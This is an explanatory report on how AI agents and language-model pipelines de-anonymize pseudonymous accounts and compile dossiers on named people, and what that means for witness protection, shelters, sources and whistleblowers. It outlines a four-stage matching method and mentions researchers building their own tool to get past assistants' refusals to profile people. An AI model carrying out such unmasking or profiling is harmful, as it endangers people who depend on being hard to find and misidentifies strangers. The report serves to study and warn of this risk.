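# AI de-anonymization and the institutions that depend on people being hard to find

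## What is practical obscurity, and who depends on it?

De-anonymization, also called re-identification, means identifying the person behind an anonymous or pseudonymous text, image, account or record. It used to take a skilled investigator many hours, so it mostly happened to people considered worth the effort. Artificial intelligence has reduced the work involved. Face search tools compare one photograph with a large collection of others. Language models can read a person's scattered posts, search the web and propose a name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) did this for one to four dollars a profile in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

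Practical obscurity is the protection a person gets when information about them is available but takes a lot of work to find and put together. Some institutions depend on it because they cannot erase the facts about the people they protect. Witness-protection programmes give people new names and move them to new towns, and police forces send officers into criminal groups under false names. Shelters for survivors of domestic violence keep their addresses quiet. Reporters promise sources that nobody will learn who they are, and whistleblower channels promise employees much the same. In this report, a protected person is anyone whose safety depends on not being found or named, and the seeker is whoever is trying to find or name them.

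Outsiders could find an obscure fact but mostly don't bother, whereas they cannot get at a secret. A woman's new address may appear in a lease, a voter roll, a parcel company's records and the background of a neighbour's photograph, and it stays obscure as long as nobody connects those records to her. In an essay published by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2013), Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger conceded that a competent and determined searcher will always succeed, but argued that the effort still deters anyone less committed. On that account, obscurity depends on how much effort a search takes, which can fall without any new fact about the person coming out. Lermen and colleagues make the same point about language models, which pick up the same signals as a good human investigator, only far more cheaply.

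### How the law came to recognize it

The phrase entered American law through a dispute over criminal records. In 1978 the CBS reporter Robert Schakne and a press-freedom group asked the FBI for the rap sheets of four brothers named Medico, whose company Pennsylvania investigators had tied to organized crime. Each entry on a rap sheet was already open to anyone willing to visit the right courthouse or sheriff's office. The FBI released three brothers' sheets as they died but withheld the sheet of the last one living. On 22 March 1989 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FBI and ruled that rap sheets as a class were exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989). The justices reasoned that compiling public entries changed the privacy interest, because they saw a large difference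 between records scattered across the country's courthouses and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information".

The losing side still has a serious objection, because the obscurity that protects a witness can also hide an official's conduct. In *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argued that arrest records do show how the government behaves, for instance in which cases prosecutors drop. It also described a later case in which a federal appeals court refused a man documents he had obtained under the same act some years earlier, on the ground that they had since become obscure.

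Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, gave the idea its fullest scholarly form. They treat obscurity as a relation between a person and a particular observer: someone is obscure to an observer who lacks the information needed to make sense of them. Online, they argue, a piece of information is obscure if it lacks at least one of four things:

- search visibility, meaning that a search engine will turn it up
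- unprotected access, meaning that no password or privacy setting stands in the way
- identification, meaning that it shows whom it concerns
- clarity, meaning that an outsider can understand it.

A post under a pseudonym lacks identification because it doesn't name its author, and an in-joke among friends lacks clarity because outsiders may not understand it. Hartzog and Stutzman wanted courts to treat obscurity as a continuum, which many courts had not done. In one case they discuss, a federal judge in Puerto Rico ruled that anything a person puts on the internet is public, whatever steps they take to shield it. The Supreme Court of Michigan, by contrast, held that university employees kept an interest in controlling who received their home addresses and telephone numbers, even when these were listed in the phone book.

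European law reached a similar position in a case about search engines. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, objected that a Google search for his name led to a 1998 newspaper notice implying he had money troubles. In *Google Spain SL and Google Inc v Gonzales* (2014), the European Court of Justice reasoned that searching for a name gives any user a structured profile of the person, built from facts that would otherwise have been impossible or very difficult to connect. Authorities may therefore order a search engine to remove certain links from the results for a person's name, even if the page stays online, after weighing the public's interest in the information. Delisting is an unusually direct remedy for lost obscurity because it only restores some of the effort needed to find the page. It applies only to searches for the person's name, so people can still find the page in other ways.

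In American search law, the same intuition is called the mosaic theory. Courts had traditionally judged each step of a police investigation separately. Under the mosaic theory, steps that are harmless one by one can together amount to a search, which the Fourth Amendment requires to be reasonable (Kerr 2012, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*). A federal appeals court took this view of 28 days of GPS tracking, and in 2012 five Supreme Court justices endorsed some version of it. Kerr thinks courts should reject the theory because judges would have to decide how much surveillance makes a mosaic, which methods count towards it and for how long, and the technology would be obsolete by the time they settled these questions. Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, illustrates the difficulty of drawing these lines by noting that police might need a warrant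 to follow a car for three months but not for three minutes.

The Supreme Court has since made it largely unnecessary to count how much phone location history police obtained. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that police conduct a search even when they obtain only about two hours of a person's location history from Google, as NC Criminal Law reported in *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). But the Fourth Amendment binds only the state, so it does not protect a witness from a gang or a survivor of abuse from a former husband.

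### Three directions of search

What a seeker has to do depends on what they hold at the start.

Someone trying to identify a whistleblower or a journalist's source starts with anonymous material, such as a leaked memo, a quotation in a news story, a complaint or a pseudonymous account. They ask who could have known the information and who writes or talks that way. Often the only candidates are a few colleagues.

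An abuser trying to find a survivor already knows their name, date of birth, parents, friends, trade and habits, and needs only their location. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records such as addresses, relatives and phone numbers, specialize in finding it. Sharma, Kadri and Adler, in *Brokering Safety*, describe how tracking a person down once took private investigators, court orders and waiting for public records to update. A buyer can now get a report for a few dollars. Survivors, they write, want obscurity for safety rather than secrecy. An abuser may also look for the pseudonym under which a former partner now posts.

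Someone looking for a relocated witness knows the old identity and must recognize the person in the new one. Criminals trying to expose an undercover officer have met the false identity and want to find the real one, or just enough of a gap in the cover story to know that it is false. Both searches depend on cross-source matching, which means linking records from different places because their details fit the same person, and on things that survive a change of name, such as a face, an accent or a lifelong hobby. Lermen and colleagues tested a rough laboratory version of this problem by cutting individual Reddit users' histories in two, leaving a year's gap between the halves, and trying to pair them up again. This resembles linking an abandoned account to its successor, but they point out that two halves of one account are naturally alike. Someone who deliberately keeps two lives apart should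 be harder to match.

The directions can also combine when a survivor changes her name, because her abuser must then find her new identity as well as her address. Sharma, Kadri and Adler interviewed a woman they call Ella, whose stalker kept finding her even though she moved to another city and changed her name, phone number and career.

| Institution | What must stay hidden | Likely seeker | What the seeker already knows | What one failure costs |
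|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness protection | The link between the old identity and the new one; the current address | The people the witness testified against, and their associates | Old name, face, relatives, habits, the testimony itself | Possibly the witness's life; at best another move and another name |
| Undercover policing | The officer's real name and employer | Members of the group under investigation | Face, voice, cover story, phone number | The officer's safety and the operation; perhaps colleagues who share the cover |
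| Domestic-violence shelters | The address of the shelter, and of each survivor who leaves it | A current or former partner | Full name, date of birth, family, friends, work history | Stalking, assault or killing; if the shelter's own address gets out, danger to every resident |
| Confidential journalistic sources | The source's name | An employer, a government agency or the subject of the story | The published story, the documents, often a list of who had access | The source's job or liberty; the trust of other sources |
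| Whistleblower channels | The name of whoever made the report | The accused manager or organization | The details of the report and who was in a position to see them | Dismissal or other retaliation; colleagues who decide to keep quiet |

The shelter row follows the accounts in *Brokering Safety*, while the other four rows are inferences from each institution's purpose. In some cases the state itself provides the information a seeker starts with. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse notes in *Public Records on the Internet* that victims' and witnesses' statements in American criminal cases go into the public file, and that for a long time those statements were shielded mainly because readers had to visit the courthouse and ask a clerk.

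Seekers also differ in money and patience, so cheap search helps some more than others. Criminal organizations and intelligence services could always pay investigators, so obscurity only delayed them. A jealous former partner or a vindictive middle manager usually couldn't afford to hire anyone. If searches become much cheaper, most of the new danger should come from people like these, who would once have given up. This inference is fairly strong, but no one has counted such seekers.

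### Three grades of evidence

Claims about de-anonymization run from police records to speculation, and it helps to sort them into three grades.

*Brokered Abuse* (2024), a book chapter on data brokers, recounts how in 2013 a stalker bought Judge Timothy Corrigan's home address for less than two dollars and later shot at the house, missing the judge's head by 1.6 inches. Ella's stalker found her and her parents, but she told her interviewers that she was not sure how he had got her parents' details. Gaps like this in the record are common, because people seldom learn which tool exposed them and institutions have every reason to keep their failures quiet. Documented cases therefore probably undercount the harm, and they rarely show whether AI played any part.

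In a controlled test, researchers try a method on subjects whose identities they can check. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then had an AI agent (a language model that searches, uses tools and follows leads over many steps with little human direction) try to work out who each user was. A test like this gives firm numbers, but its subjects had not been hiding. The researchers say these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. They did not run the agent on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts, for ethical reasons.

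An inference is a conclusion drawn from documented cases and controlled tests. One example is the claim that an abuser could use such an agent to find a survivor who posts under a pseudonym. Stalkers do buy addresses, and agents do identify forum users, but the evidence for each comes from a different setting.

### Precision, recall, candidate pool and base rate

Controlled tests of de-anonymization report their results using a few terms, including candidate pool and base rate. Suppose a hotel finds 100 coats after a conference, and a clerk tries to match them to names on the guest list using each coat's size and the contents of its pockets. The guest list is the candidate pool, the set of people the clerk searches for a match. Some coats belong to day visitors who are not on the list. If 80 of the 100 coats belong to listed guests, the base rate is 80%, which is the chance, before any search,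 that a given coat's owner is in the pool.

If the clerk puts the right owner's name on 60% of the 80 guests' coats, leaves the rest of them untagged, and wrongly puts a guest's name on one in ten of the 20 day visitors' coats, that makes 48 right tags and 2 wrong ones. Precision is the share of tags that are right, here 48 out of 50, or 96%. Recall is the share of findable owners the clerk correctly identifies, here 48 out of 80, or 60%.

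If only 10 of the 100 coats belonged to listed guests and the clerk were as skilled as before, the clerk would tag 6 correctly and 9 wrongly. Recall would still be 60%, but precision would fall to 40%. A longer guest list also makes matching harder, because more people on it will fit the same coat.

Published results depend on the size of the candidate pool and on the base rate, which is the chance that the target is in the pool. In most of their experiments, Lermen and colleagues fix the pool size and assume a base rate of 100%, which they call a best case for the attacker. They vary both only in separate tests. A stranger searching a whole platform for someone who may not use it has far worse odds. An employer looking for a leaker may have better odds, because if thirty people opened the file, the employer starts with a pool of thirty and a base rate close to 100%.

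Low precision and high recall harm different people. When precision is low, someone with no connection to the matter gets the dismissal letter or the visit at night. Recall matters more to an institution that is protecting people, and even low recall can be alarming. If a programme hides 400 people and somebody runs a search on all of them, a recall of 5% exposes 20.

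## How well can AI link an anonymous account to a real person?

Researchers first learned to identify anonymous people on a large scale using structured data. Netflix removed subscribers' names from their film ratings and published the ratings for a contest to improve its recommendations. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of ratings could identify one subscriber's record, and they matched records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method, now known as the Netflix Prize attack, scored every record by how well it matched the few ratings they already knew. Agreement on an obscure film counted for more than agreement on a blockbuster, and small errors in stars or dates did not rule a record out. The method declared a match only when the best record scored well above the second best.

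The older matching program needed data already arranged in columns and someone able to write and tune it. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to AI agents that had only plain-language instructions. They drew 1,000 Netflix users, added errors to a few of each target's ratings, and had each method look for the target's record among the 1,000. With eight known ratings, the older program and an agent running GPT-5 both succeeded about 99% of the time. With only two, the GPT-5 agent found 79.2% of targets and the older program found between 56.0% and 60.2%, depending on its settings. An agent running Claude 4.5 found 53.3%, with wide swings between samples. On structured data, the agents' advantage was modest and depended on the model. Their main benefit was that nobody had to design the matching method.

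Older methods could do little with free text. Ko and colleagues gave a web-connected agent 40 search histories from the logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They excluded histories in which people searched for their own names, then chose ones that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. In ten cases, the agent named a person and the researchers could corroborate the match with public evidence. Because they chose these histories for their rich detail, the 25% rate doesn't show how many ordinary histories would identify the people who wrote them.

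### The four stages

Lermen and colleagues kept the outline of the Netflix method but rebuilt it to work on ordinary writing. Suppose someone wants to identify the person behind an anonymous forum account and has a large collection of named professional profiles.

In the extraction stage, a language model reads the account's posts and writes a short description of the author, including their occupation, city, hobbies, opinions and other details they let slip. The model has to build this description from jokes, complaints and arguments, whereas Netflix's ratings were already organized in columns.

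The search stage turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. Software can then find the nearest profiles among tens of thousands using very little computation. This filter is crude. In one of the Reddit tests, it ranked the right person first only about 60% of the time, but placed them among the closest 15 in about 80% of cases.

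A language model then compares the anonymous description with each candidate on that shortlist and picks the most likely match, or in some versions can pick nobody. It can weigh details that similarity scores obscure, such as two people sharing a city and a profession but finishing university ten years apart. In some tests, a more capable model checked the pick.

In the calibration step, the system gives each proposed match a confidence score and returns no name if the score is below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff produces fewer names, but a larger share of them are correct. Lermen and colleagues also tried a tournament in which a model compared proposed matches two at a time and ranked them by plausibility. This method needs a large batch of targets, so it would suit someone unmasking a whole forum rather than someone looking for one person.

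Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers could reliably block the method, because it relies on summarizing, searching and ranking, which are everyday uses of language models.

### How often it finds the right person

In the open-web test on 338 Hacker News users, a single AI agent worked without this pipeline. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest, for 67% recall at 90% precision. The researchers had removed direct identifiers but left in employers, home towns, colleagues' names and local businesses.

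The agent did less well on two smaller groups of Reddit users. It identified 13 of 25 academics and gave wrong names for five others. It identified 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice and gave a wrong name for one other. Lermen and colleagues attribute the weaker result to what people posted, since many of the career-advice users discussed software in general terms and never mentioned an employer or a project.

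An agent on the open web is hard to study because nobody can hold the candidate pool constant or tell how much the search engine contributed. So the researchers ran the pipeline on three closed collections, in which every target had a true match in the pool.

| Test | People sought | Candidate pool | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Netflix-style method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
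| From a LinkedIn profile to the same person's Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| From a general film forum on Reddit to smaller film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| From a Reddit user's earlier comments to later ones | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The LinkedIn test resembles the situation of an abuser or employer who knows a person's name and wants to find their pseudonymous account. Recall was 45.1% at 99% precision, or roughly 445 people identified correctly and four or five incorrectly. Embedding search alone reached 4.4% recall at that precision, so most of the gain came from having a model read the shortlist.

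The older method's 0.1% exaggerates the contrast, because to run it the researchers had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as a programming language or a city. In the test by Ko and colleagues, it did far better on film ratings, the data it was built for. The 45.1% is not very stable either. Lermen and colleagues' analysis of pool size gives 33.0% for what appears to be the same pool at the same precision. When the cutoff allows only four or five errors, one or two confident mistakes can change the result substantially, which may explain the gap.

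Recall fell slowly as the pool of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% with a million candidates, but no one has tested this. Small pools matter more to a whistleblower or a journalist's source, whose employer may have only a few suspects. Recall was 90% with ten candidates and 82% with a hundred, though a leaked memo would usually reveal much less about its author than years of forum posts.

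The film test is harder because the profiles contained only what people had written about films. At 90% precision, the system correctly matched 3.1% of people who had discussed only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. Only 241 of the 9,781 users had that much overlap, and the test excluded anyone with none. The trend still matters for anyone who keeps up an old interest under a new name, because every further post on the subject gives the system another detail to match.

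### People who expected anonymity

The closest thing to a test on people who expected anonymity used 1,250 interviews that the AI developer Anthropic published in December 2025. In them, an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details, and the script for the largest group assured participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

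Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists discussed published work, and used a commercially available model with web search to look for each publication. Li confirmed six matches by comparing the interview with the paper. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. A match to a jointly written paper only narrows the search to its authors, but some of the works were dissertations, which have one author, so the match identifies the interviewee. In a seventh case, the project still seemed to be under review, and the model found earlier papers by a heavily overlapping group of authors. More of the interviews will probably become identifiable as such projects are published.

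Some of the scientists had criticized colleagues or admitted to doubts about their own skills. Li told Anthropic about the matches a day after the release and suggested taking the interviews down. The company replied that participants had consented to publication of their raw transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

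Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It proposed names for 11, and the researchers rejected two because the transcripts contradicted them. The remaining nine are about 7% of all 125 scientists. Neither team had an answer key, so a match counts as correct here if a careful reader found it convincing.

In October 2026 the same laboratory went through all 1,250 interviews. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports confident answers for 124 of them on the first pass, but 60 pointed to the published dataset itself, three to businesses, and only 61 to an individual. Because a model's searches vary from run to run, Wen and Li repeated the attempts and kept a name only if it came up in at least three runs out of four. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Repetition removes lucky guesses, but a model can also make the same mistake in all four runs. An earlier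 paper from the laboratory, *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), counted 53 matches in the same interviews under a different rule, which also accepted a small group such as a paper's co-authors.

The identification rate was 3.4% overall but about a quarter among scientists who discussed published work, largely because of how much the web holds about each person. Scientists have papers, project pages and staff profiles online, while most office workers have much less that a search could connect with an interview about their working day.

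Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, so that the correct identities were known. They took the details from web pages those people had linked to, and removed names and other direct identifiers. The five best AI set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews, about fourteen times the rate in the real ones. The choice of people probably accounts for much of the difference, since the group included many journalists, filmmakers and company founders with pages to find. Results also varied widely by occupation within the group. Averaged over all the set-ups, the AI gave confident and correct answers for 51% of professors and 6% of actors, who share their film credits with large casts.

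Wen and Li also found that once the right person's name appeared anywhere in the search results, the agents identified that person 91% of the time. The main difficulty was getting the name to appear, which no set-up managed for more than about half of the interviews. A person with no findable page is much better protected than one whose page merely looks unremarkable. Even without web access, three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, named between 15% and 28% of the subjects from what they had learned in training.

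The models' confidence ratings would help someone trying to identify an account's owner. For the six strongest set-ups with web access, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked high confidence. The errors could harm other people, because when the right name had come up in the results but the system settled on somebody else, it named a specific wrong person in 82% of cases.

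### When the person may not be there to find

Outside the closed tests, a seeker often cannot be sure that the target is in the pool at all. An abuser searching a forum for a former partner doesn't know whether she posts there at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how precision changes with that uncertainty:

Precision = πTPR / (πTPR + πFMR + (1 − π)FPIR)

- π (the Greek letter pi) is the base rate.
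- TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of findable people for whom the system names somebody else.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of people missing from the pool for whom it names anyone at all.

The top line counts the right answers, and the bottom line adds the two kinds of wrong answer. As an invented example, take a system that finds half of the findable people (TPR 0.50), confuses 2% of them with someone else (FMR 0.02), and wrongly names someone for 1% of those who aren't in the pool (FPIR 0.01). Over a million searches it would do this:

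| Base rate (π) | Findable people | Right names | Wrong names for findable people | Names given for people not in the pool | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 20,000 | 0 | about 96% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 9,900 | about 33% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 9,999 | about 0.5% |

In the last row, the system names about 200 wrong people for every right one only because it has many more chances to be wrong.

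One of the paper's claims is hard to accept. Lermen and colleagues report that their method, without the tournament, still reaches at least 9% recall at 90% precision when only one query in 10,000 has a match. In a million searches, 100 would have a match, and at 9% recall the method would identify nine of them correctly. To keep 90% precision, it could make only one wrong identification, which is a false positive rate of about one in a million.

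The test of the false-match rate used 5,000 queries with no true match, so even one error would give a rate of one in 5,000, which is 200 times the one in a million needed. Zero errors at the strictest cutoff would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 5,000. At that rate, precision for the one-in-10,000 case would be about 1.5%. Showing a rate of one in a million would take about three million non-matching queries without a false match.

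The reported result may simply follow from setting FPIR to zero. The last term of the formula then disappears, π cancels out, and precision no longer depends on how rare matches are. This would produce the pattern Lermen and colleagues describe, with recall levelling off at around 9% as matches get rarer. The claim may still be true, but 5,000 queries cannot establish it. Even if those queries produced no false matches of either kind, they would support 90% precision at 9% recall only if at least about 6% of the people sought were in the pool.

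That is still enough for many seekers. Someone who already suspects that a person uses a particular small forum has a much higher base rate than 6%. But a seeker who searches a large platform without such a lead would have to check nearly every name by hand or accuse many strangers.

### People who are harder to find

A second limit is that the Hacker News users had not been hiding. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate recall. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to other people, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often about an ordinary profile.

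Even if they are right about that, the agent's precision would not carry over to people who hide. The agent made 25 errors among its 338 subjects. If people who hide were ten times harder to find and the agent still made 25 errors, it would get about 23 names right, and its precision would drop from 90% to just under half. A seeker could raise the cutoff to get fewer wrong names, but would then find even fewer of the people they were looking for. How much harder people who hide are to find is unknown.

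Court rulings offer some evidence about people who did not choose to be public. Many European courts replace names in rulings before publishing them. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested models on 7,673 rulings from 2019, working with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which could check the guesses. The models identified one person. In the same study, GPT-4 gave at least part of the right name for 71% of Wikipedia biographies with the name removed. Famous people appear far more often in a model's training data than most people in lawsuits do.

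The researchers then tested the models on seven rulings whose subjects they had already identified by hand from news reports. No model could name anyone from the ruling alone. When software also supplied relevant passages from a collection of news articles, GPT-4 identified five of the seven, though it gave a full name for only one. The two it missed were the ones the researchers had found easiest to identify.

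In most of the newer results, outside material matters more than anything in the ruling. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) found that a model recovered more of the blanked-out words when it had more background text. Their follow-up, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), tested a model on 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. With case summaries and legal reports to draw on, the model restored between 5% and 8% of the direct identifiers, such as names. When its background text included the original judgments, it restored up to 81.5%, because it could copy the answers from the uncensored text. The 5% to 8% result may understate what current systems can do, since the model had only four billion parameters and could not search the web.

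People also have difficulty de-anonymizing court rulings. In Evert's *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (2025), six people had 35 minutes for each of ten German verdicts, chosen for their many telling details. They identified no private individuals and produced many false matches, including a press report of a similar accident that happened exactly one month apart from the one in the verdict. They did identify an insurance company from the format of a case number and a city from its rent index. In a separate set of 17 more prominent cases, a few attempts succeeded, mostly because newspapers had covered the case.

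Companies have been easier to identify than people. According to Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*, University of Zurich researchers collected 122,218 Swiss Supreme Court decisions and concluded that mining large amounts of data could undo their anonymity. Nyffenegger and colleagues write that earlier Swiss work of this kind, such as matching drugs mentioned in rulings with public records, successfully identified companies but was limited to very specific kinds of cases.

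None of these court tests gave a 2026 agent free use of the web. Wen and Li's results suggest that such an agent could do much better. On 143 artificial interviews that at least one system had already solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42% with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95%. The low figures for rulings are therefore probably out of date for people whose cases reached the newspapers. Identifying anyone else would still depend on there being information about them online.

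## How much can an AI agent find out about a named person?

Many people trying to find someone already know the person's name but not their street, their new employer or the cousin who took them in. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information an AI agent can now find. They gave the agent a name, and it wrote a dossier on the person. Some of the same researchers had worked on the earlier study that matched Hacker News users to their real names.

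The agent used only sources that anyone can query online and had no access to closed government or company systems. *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian press account of the study, lists social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks. The agent needed a name and enough extra detail to tell the person from others with the same name. It then searched, formed guesses, checked them and wrote up the results almost without help. According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese press account, the researchers withheld the agent's design because of the risk of misuse. Both accounts summarize the same paper, so their agreement on its figures does not independently confirm them.

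### What the dossiers contained

The agent investigated about 140 people who had consented, and 89 of them read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. Respondents rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate of the time a person would need to compile something comparable was 30 hours, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. The roughly one-third of volunteers who never finished might have given different ratings.

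The median reader counted 11 surprising findings. Both press accounts report that about 80% of readers had at least one especially striking finding, but 爱范儿 describes this as one that shocked the reader and Antipov as one the reader thought extremely hard to find. Only Antipov's definition would show much about the agent's skill, since an easily found fact can still be shocking. Among the readers, 27% saw a potential for serious harm in what the agent had collected, 42% said AI assistants should usually refuse this kind of job, and 14% said they should usually help.

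One volunteer was sure his home address appeared nowhere online, but the agent worked it out from his email domain, which combined an abbreviation of the street with the house number. Another was surprised that the agent had linked her to her father, an army officer, because neither had ever mentioned the relationship in public. The agent uncovered an affair by working out when two of a third volunteer's relationships took place and noticing that they overlapped. A fourth dossier described how a volunteer's father had disappeared, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know.

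Paleka and colleagues report that the agent did more than run ordinary web searches. For instance, it guessed the addresses of unadvertised parts of websites and inferred people's time zones from when they saved computer code. Removing a page from search results, the remedy that the European Court of Justice gave Mario Costeja González, would not hide traces like these.

For a survivor of abuse, the home addresses are the most dangerous of these findings. The identities of unlisted relatives are nearly as dangerous, because someone who cannot find a woman can follow her brother or frighten her mother. A relocated witness whose family stayed behind faces the same risk. The agent also linked some volunteers to anonymous accounts, where a person might mention a new town or job more freely than under their own name. The photographs could also help someone find a person, since a recent picture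 can be used for face search or shown to people who might recognize them.

Some of the material came from posts by volunteers' relatives and friends. A survivor who closes all her accounts can still appear in her sister's holiday pictures or a cousin's thank-you note after a wedding. She may not know these posts exist, and she cannot delete them herself.

### The contest with professional investigators

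Volunteers can judge whether a dossier is true, but most don't know how hard it was to compile. So the researchers also hired three professional private investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, and gave them and the agent the same 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The questions covered family ties, romantic relationships, places of residence and other personal details. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

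| | Share of questions answered correctly | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Professional investigators, after about four hours | 55% | $284 |
| Agent on a small budget | 55% | $16 |
| Agent on a larger budget | 78% | $70 |

The first two rows are the basis for the claim in the paper's abstract that agents match professionals at one-eighteenth of the cost. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could.

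The investigators have only one score, at about four hours of work, while the agent has scores at two budgets. In eight hours, the investigators would presumably have answered more questions, but they would have cost about $570, eight times what the agent spent to reach 78%. Each of the seven volunteers accounted for about a seventh of the questions, so one person with an unusually full or empty online record could have moved the scores noticeably.

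The rules also barred the investigators from visiting places, interviewing people and using some sources that are unavailable online. An investigator who finds nothing recent online would normally drive past the last known address and talk to the neighbours. Such legwork matters most when somebody is hiding, because online records run out. The contest therefore shows only that an agent can match professionals at desk research on a small number of people who had left something to find.

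### What it costs to profile many people

The volunteers' estimate of 30 hours, priced at the investigators' average rate, puts a dossier at $2,160 by hand, against about $100 by agent.

| People profiled | Hours of human work | Cost by hand | Cost by agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | $2,160 | $100 |
| 30 | 900 | $64,800 | $3,000 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | $21.6 million | $1 million |

Thirty hours is a guess by people who mostly don't investigate others for a living, and the true figure may be much lower. But if a person's time costs $72 an hour, the agent is cheaper for any job that would take a person more than about an hour and 25 minutes. If the real figure were ten hours, the agent would still cost about a seventh as much. An hour of professional checking per dossier would narrow the gap by raising the agent's cost to $172.

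The first row is the one that matters to most abuse survivors. A former partner who could never have afforded two thousand dollars for an investigator might be able to afford a hundred. The second row describes an employer who knows that one of thirty people leaked a memo and could profile all of them, looking for a link to the reporter such as a shared university or a brother-in-law at the newspaper. Only a large organization would want 10,000 dossiers, and Paleka and colleagues worry most about governments, which could use them against people for what they say. All of these uses are inferences from the price.

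Someone trying to find a person also needs an agent that will do the search. Lin, Pi and colleagues, in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, report that Claude and ChatGPT's research tool often refused when asked directly to compile a profile of a person. Their small group at the University of California, San Diego then built a system that, given only a name, compiled what they call a surprisingly rich profile. They tested it only on members of the team and their findings are qualitative, so the study shows only that a few people with technical skills can get around the refusals by building their own tool.

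### How often the dossiers were wrong

Almost 97% of the readers found at least one error in their dossier. The researchers had the dossiers of 20 volunteers checked claim by claim. About 3% of the claims were false, and another 2% or so could not be settled.

The two figures are compatible because the dossiers are long. If each claim independently had a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with about 115 claims would have a 97% chance of containing at least one false claim. A 12,800-word text probably contains more claims than that.

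Many of the errors were harmless. A family had set up a Facebook account for its cat, and the agent took the cat for the volunteer's sister. But it also wrongly concluded that another volunteer had exaggerated their achievements, an accusation that volunteer thought could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false claims were serious enough to do major harm. If three or four of the 115 claims in a dossier are false, there would be roughly one seriously harmful falsehood for every two dossiers, or about 4,500 in 10,000 dossiers. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the 20 checked volunteers were typical, and it would rise with the number of claims in a dossier.

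Lin and colleagues describe how these mistakes get in. Their system gathers as much as it can and sorts it out later, so it picks up facts about other people with the subject's name. Old jobs and affiliations stay online long after they stop being true, and third-party sites copy them. The system gives more weight to a claim that several sources support, which is sensible as long as the sources are independent. But if five data brokers bought the same outdated record, an old address can look as if five sources had confirmed it.

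### Why a wrong address is dangerous

The volunteers could spot mistakes because they were reading about their own lives, but someone looking for another person can check only what he already knows. Suppose a man commissions a dossier on his former wife. It correctly gives her parents' names, the year of the wedding and the office where she used to work, then lists an address in another city. Because the details he can check are right, he has good reason to believe the address too, even if it is wrong.

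An agent may get many details right about a person in hiding, but that is poor evidence that it has her current address right. Years of records and posts may document her old life, while the agent may take her current address from a single listing that is out of date or belongs to someone with the same name. If she has been careful, the agent will have even less to go on. The error rate for the current addresses of people in hiding is therefore probably well above the 3% for claims in general, though no one has measured it.

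The person who answers the door at that address could be a later tenant or someone with the same name. They will deny knowing her, but a friend sheltering her would do the same, so the visitor may not believe them. Even if only 3% of the addresses listed as current were wrong, 10,000 dossiers would send seekers to 300 wrong homes. Neither press account reports that anyone was harmed this way, so the danger to strangers is an inference.

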